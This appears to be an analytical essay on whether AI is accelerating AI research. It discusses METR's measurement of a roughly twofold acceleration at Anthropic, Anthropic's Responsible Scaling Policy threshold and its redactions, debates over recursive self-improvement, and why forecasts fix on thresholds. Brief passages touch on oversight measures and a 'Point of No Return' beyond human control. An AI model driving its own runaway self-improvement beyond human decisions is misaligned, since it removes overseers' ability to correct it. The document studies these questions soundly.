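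Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. A small METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time workers. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main public measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

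That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. All these ratios assume that a point on the index is worth the same at every level.

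Unreleased models account for much of the apparent change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise the same pace as before. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

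METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland and colleagues use this figure in their forecasts. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

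Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to estimate r. The public evidence makes a speed-up likely, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about AI's role in it.

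Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the feedback is above the threshold. Adding a large amount of AI labour to a company's human staff speeds the company up at any value of r. The extra speed fades as the easier ideas run out, unless r is high enough for the pace to keep rising without matching increases in chips and staff. One year of data isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

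Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Extra requirements apply when progress becomes twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. That same week, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders only that it might cross it imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by 15 July. A company can measure a doubled pace more easily than r, but Anthropic chose the factor of two, much as survey writers choose their milestones.

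### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra reasons that because training compute also raises capability, doubling overall progress through better algorithms requires improving them two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of that speedup. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so a company needs ever more labour to sustain it. Cotra estimates that labour must become roughly ten times as productive overall, but calls this figure very uncertain.

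A tenfold speed-up here means every researcher thinks, reads, types and attends meetings ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, since they would have to coordinate. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

Kwa's estimate, from July, was much lower. If coding was half of researchers' work and code output rose eightfold, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. He lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for more verbose and less useful code, and assumed that AI helped only with coding. With Greenblatt's exponents, a speed-up of 2.8 would make software research overall about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a speed-up of 3.5. Kwa's calculation leaves out the training compute and the harder ideas that raise Cotra's figure to ten, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

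Self-reports are weak evidence for either figure. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that an earlier model had produced even a fourfold speed-up.

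Experiments can partly replace self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI, and a script's running time is very easy to check, so it is weak evidence about researchers' work as a whole.

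The role of computing power is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. When he accounts for this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because training a final model uses only part of a company's research compute. The distinction matters for an intelligence explosion because a company can copy better software at once, but has to buy more chips or take them from other uses.

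### Diminishing returns and research that is hard to check

The writer Ramez Naam, who compared METR's time horizons with company data, also doubts that the feedback is strong enough. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. If the loop works like a chain reaction, then by this estimate each gain leads to another that is a tenth to a fifth as large, and all the later gains together add only 11% to 25% to the first.

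Naam argues that returns diminish sharply, that the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain it. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He wrote in September, before METR published its assessment, which weakens this last point but not the others. Cotra also accepts that ideas get harder to find, but she concludes that AI must already be helping enormously, while Naam concludes that its help will run out. A temporary doubling of the pace would be consistent with both conclusions, and Naam says that better data could change his mind.

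The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he takes recursive self-improvement seriously as a possible break with the past, but expects no laboratory milestone that suddenly puts everyone out of work. He notes that many programming teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers. In a comment on Anthropic's automation figures, he predicts that AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. As in the shoe example, if that work can't be sped up, automating 99% of research could make research at most 100 times as fast.

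A hundredfold limit would still allow a dramatic takeoff, so it matters a great deal how much work is left to humans and how quickly AI learns to do it. In ronbodkin's takeoff model, AI improves faster at running good experiments than at judging what the results are worth in real use, because that judgement is hard to check.

The slower skill improves by half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, which delays AI that beats top experts at nearly everything by 20 months. The slower skill doesn't prevent the takeoff, because even slow learning speeds up when the rest of research does. The rate of half a standard deviation is an assumption, and a lower rate would mean a longer delay.

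Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, although he allows that research taste may be improving more slowly than most. A fixed two-year lag would delay the intelligence explosion by two years, but if judgement improved more slowly, the gap would widen every year and weak judgement would increasingly limit the gains from faster progress in checkable research.

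## Why singularity accounts emphasise thresholds

The mathematics of an intelligence explosion includes a threshold, the strength of feedback above which progress sustains itself. Most other forecasts of AI progress use smooth curves with no special point, yet people remember them for a named event or date. The table shows where the threshold comes from in nine cases.

| Case | Curve | Named threshold | Origin of the threshold |
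|---|---|---|---|
| Population equation of 1960 | Hyperbola | Infinite population on 13 November 2026 | The curve |
| Solar and wind power | Exponential for cost, S-curve for adoption | Inflection point in adoption | The curve |
| Kurzweil's Singularity | Exponential or slightly faster | A year's new computers a billion times as powerful as all human brains | A chosen level |
| METR's time horizon | Exponential | A horizon of one work-month | A chosen level |
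| Ge and colleagues' S-curve | Logistic | Inflection point on 6 June 2025 | The curve |
| *AI 2027* | Superexponential, infinite after 45 months | Superhuman coder | A chosen level |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Two straight lines | Faster growth from 2024 | A change in the process |
| Expert surveys | None | Machines better than people at every task | A chosen level |
| Intelligence explosion | Hyperbolic if feedback is strong enough | AI takes over the research that improves it | A change in the process |

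Thresholds that come from a curve have a poor record. World population stopped following its hyperbola decades before the predicted date, AI models soon passed the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' S-curve, and the inflection points for wind and solar power in some countries moved when growth picked up again. Thresholds that come from a change in the process are better supported but hard to date. When Epoch AI looked for a single break in each trend, it found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October.

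Forecasters chose the other four thresholds themselves, so the mathematics can't explain why thresholds are so prominent. The reasons have to come from the people who make and use the forecasts.

### Exponential growth bias

Smooth growth may feel sudden because people are bad at extending an exponential by intuition. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people an index of pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. A straight line through the last two values gives 613. In their experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the subjects to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

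Later studies found the same bias outside the laboratory. Levy and Tasoff (2016) gave a representative sample of Americans questions about compound growth, with money for accurate answers. About a third were classed as fully biased, meaning that they ignored compounding. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans perceived the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear. Unlike Wagenaar and Sagaria, they found that warning people about the bias reduced it, and the warning also increased support for social distancing. Schonger and Sele (2021) described an epidemic's growth to one group as a daily percentage and to another as a doubling time. The bias was much smaller with doubling times, even though growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days.

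This bias could make any exponential seem to have just taken off. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months, and each year someone predicts that it will grow by the same amount as it did the year before. The true value will be more than four times the forecast every year, so each year will look like the one when growth took off.

But the bias explains surprise at rapid growth better than it explains the emphasis on milestones. METR and the AI Futures Project fit their curves with software, usually on logarithmic axes, and METR reports its trend as a doubling time, the format that misleads people least. Someone who extends growth in a straight line should also expect milestones too late or never, so they are unlikely to forecast a singularity. Participants in the experiments gave numbers rather than stories, so any link between the bias and the appeal of thresholds is an inference.

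### Apocalypse and the singularity

Some scholars think the threshold comes from older religious stories about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, he finds dissatisfaction with the present world and the limits of the body, the expectation that the world will soon be transformed, and the promise of new bodies for the people who will live in it.

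In his essay for The Technium, Kelly compares the Singularity with the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers into heaven without their dying. In both cases, believers expect that their bodies will be repaired and their minds filled with wisdom in the near future. The change is also expected to be sudden. Paul writes in his first letter to the Corinthians that the living will be changed "in the twinkling of an eye". In Kelly's summary of Kurzweil, anyone who survives until about 2040 can become immortal. A story like this needs a date to separate the people who will be saved from those who die too early.

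Company leaders also promise that AI will solve humanity's problems. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote the investor Masayoshi Son, who said at a White House announcement in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would then solve problems that people had never imagined they could solve. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that companies' constant claims that AGI is near bias debates about AI's effects on society.

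The religious comparison implies that people will expect the singularity within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in 2012 with 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that predictors chose dates just before their own expected deaths. More than a third of the predictions did fall 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off to refute easily.

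The usual reply is that an idea's origins don't make it false. People told stories about fire from the sky long before physicists built nuclear weapons, and those stories weren't evidence that the weapons were impossible. Good's argument about machines that design better machines depends on how much each design improves the next, which researchers can study without settling where the idea came from. Likewise, a financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but doesn't refute it.

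The comparison fits Kurzweil better than it fits most of the later forecasts. A horizon of one work-month promises nobody eternal life.

### How Anthropic turns a rate into a yes or no

A rule that requires action must specify when to act. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although a model just below that line is hardly safer than one just above it. Contracts can also set thresholds, as in an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI.

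A threshold also lets people support the same rule even when they disagree about timing. Open Philanthropy makes this point about if-then commitments, in which a developer promises precautions if its AI reaches a certain capability. Someone who expects that capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both support the promise. The promise works only if the developer can measure the capability accurately.

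The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
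- It is plausible that the automation of research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even further.

The threshold of progress becoming "twice as fast" is measured on a logarithmic scale. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling the amount added in a year, from 8 to 16 times the starting level, would give only a 17-fold gain.

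Until April 2026, the wording could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) then clarified that it meant the pace of capability gains. The difference matters because a METR researcher estimated in July that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which would already have met the productivity standard.

Between August and November, the answer changed from no to yes while the published estimates stayed close to 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through Anthropic's documents, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

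| Document | Estimated acceleration | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 | No |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2 (METR calculated 1.97 from its figures) | Plausibly |
| METR's reviews, 5 November | About 2 | Plausibly by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards no |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | None given | Not by this model, but uncertain |
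| Anthropic's filing for its share sale, 10 November | None given | Yes, based on expected future models |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. If its range is treated as a probability distribution, METR's later benchmark estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) implies about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Reporting only "less than 2" omits most of what Anthropic knew, and according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

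The finding in November depended on the word "expect". Benchmark scores measure the results of past research, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Zinner reports that Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened. Allowing forecasts avoids the delay but makes the finding harder to check. The filing doesn't name the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts of future models' scores from METR's assessment.

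In February 2026, Anthropic had already written that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

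The consequences of a yes have also changed. Under the first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with what Semafor describes as more flexible responses. Crossing the research threshold now calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but doesn't commit to following them on its own. Milder consequences give a company less reason to read 1.97 as a no, but they also make a yes less important.

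EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a separate policy on how fast AI development should go, to complement its rules about dangerous models.

The need to make decisions is the strongest explanation for the emphasis on thresholds, because it applies even to people who think progress is perfectly smooth. Mowshowitz accepts that AI won't begin to improve itself at one exact moment, but still finds it useful to name a point where the process has clearly begun. He also names a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point depends on what people can still do, so it could arrive without any bend in a chart of AI capability.

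### Dates that can be checked

A date makes a forecast easy to check. *Newsweek* could return to the 1960 population equation 66 years later, on the date the equation gave. Nobody could have done this with a warning that population growth was getting dangerously fast.

But a forecast can be precise without a threshold. METR's November result, for example, shows roughly how close Cotra came with her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon. Had she forecast only that AI would reach 24 hours, a near miss would have been as wrong as an enormous one. METR's comparison of growth rates at Anthropic also shows that people can test a claim of acceleration once they agree on a scale and a baseline.

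A good milestone for scoring forecasts has a narrow test, such as a proof of a particular theorem. People may not agree on whether a milestone like AGI has been reached, so scoring explains why forecasters give dates, but not why they attach them to such a milestone.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tries to describe a singularity that doesn't happen at a single moment in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He writes that the takeoff has started and that life is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He describes progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so that each wonder becomes routine before the next arrives. The blog *Faster, Please!* summarises the mechanism as several feedback loops running at once, so no single step has to be decisive. AI improves research, research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure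 for still more powerful AI.

Yet the essay still uses thresholds, both in its first sentence, which places humanity past the "event horizon", and in its forecasts. Altman expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out the first of these forecasts. The event horizon can't be tested in the same way, because Altman doesn't specify what anyone would see on either side of it.

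Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what would come after superintelligent AI.

Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* objects that the essay it criticises tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default outcome is clearly bad. Smooth growth in capability is not reassuring by itself, because its consequences can be much more abrupt.

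### Smooth progress and abrupt effects

After the release of OpenAI's o3 model renewed the debate about whether AGI already existed, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AGI, the most famous milestone, wouldn't be a useful one under any definition. Their objection goes further than the usual one, that nobody agrees on a definition. They argue that businesses and governments wouldn't know what to do from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked and whose military value was immediate.

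According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, they think AI's important effects will depend on long-term adoption by people and organisations rather than on sudden breakthroughs. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor compares AI to electricity and the internet, and expects its impact to unfold over decades. Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors made them much more productive, so the date of the first good motor was a poor guide to when the benefits would arrive.

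Their objection is strong against AGI as a general label but weaker against a threshold tied to a specific action, such as Anthropic's. It also doesn't rule out abrupt effects from gradual improvement.

Suppose AI does nine of the ten steps in a job and a person does the last, which costs the employer $6. AI could do that step to the same standard for $24, including the cost of checking its work, and this price halves every four months. It is $12 after four months, $6 after eight, and $3 after a year. The price falls smoothly, but the cheaper option switches from the person to the AI after eight months.

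Employment might rise just before the jobs disappear. Automating nine of the ten steps makes the product cheaper, and if customers then buy much more of it, the employer may hire more people for the step that still needs a person. Someone who extended the employment trend at that point would forecast further growth. The transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919 for a similar reason.

How abruptly the whole economy would change depends on how much the switching point varies between employers. If the price at which AI becomes worthwhile differs by a factor of 16 between the first employer and the last, the switch spreads over four halvings, or 16 months. With a factor of 1,000, it takes about 40 months. Employers also need time to reorganise, and some will keep a person because the law requires a human signature or because customers insist. If those delays range from one year to twenty, diffusion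 determines the pace and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, even though individual workplaces change suddenly.

AI companies are the most likely exception, because they can use a new model in their own research before they release it, without waiting for customers or regulators. An abrupt change in AI research could therefore come years before one in most other jobs.
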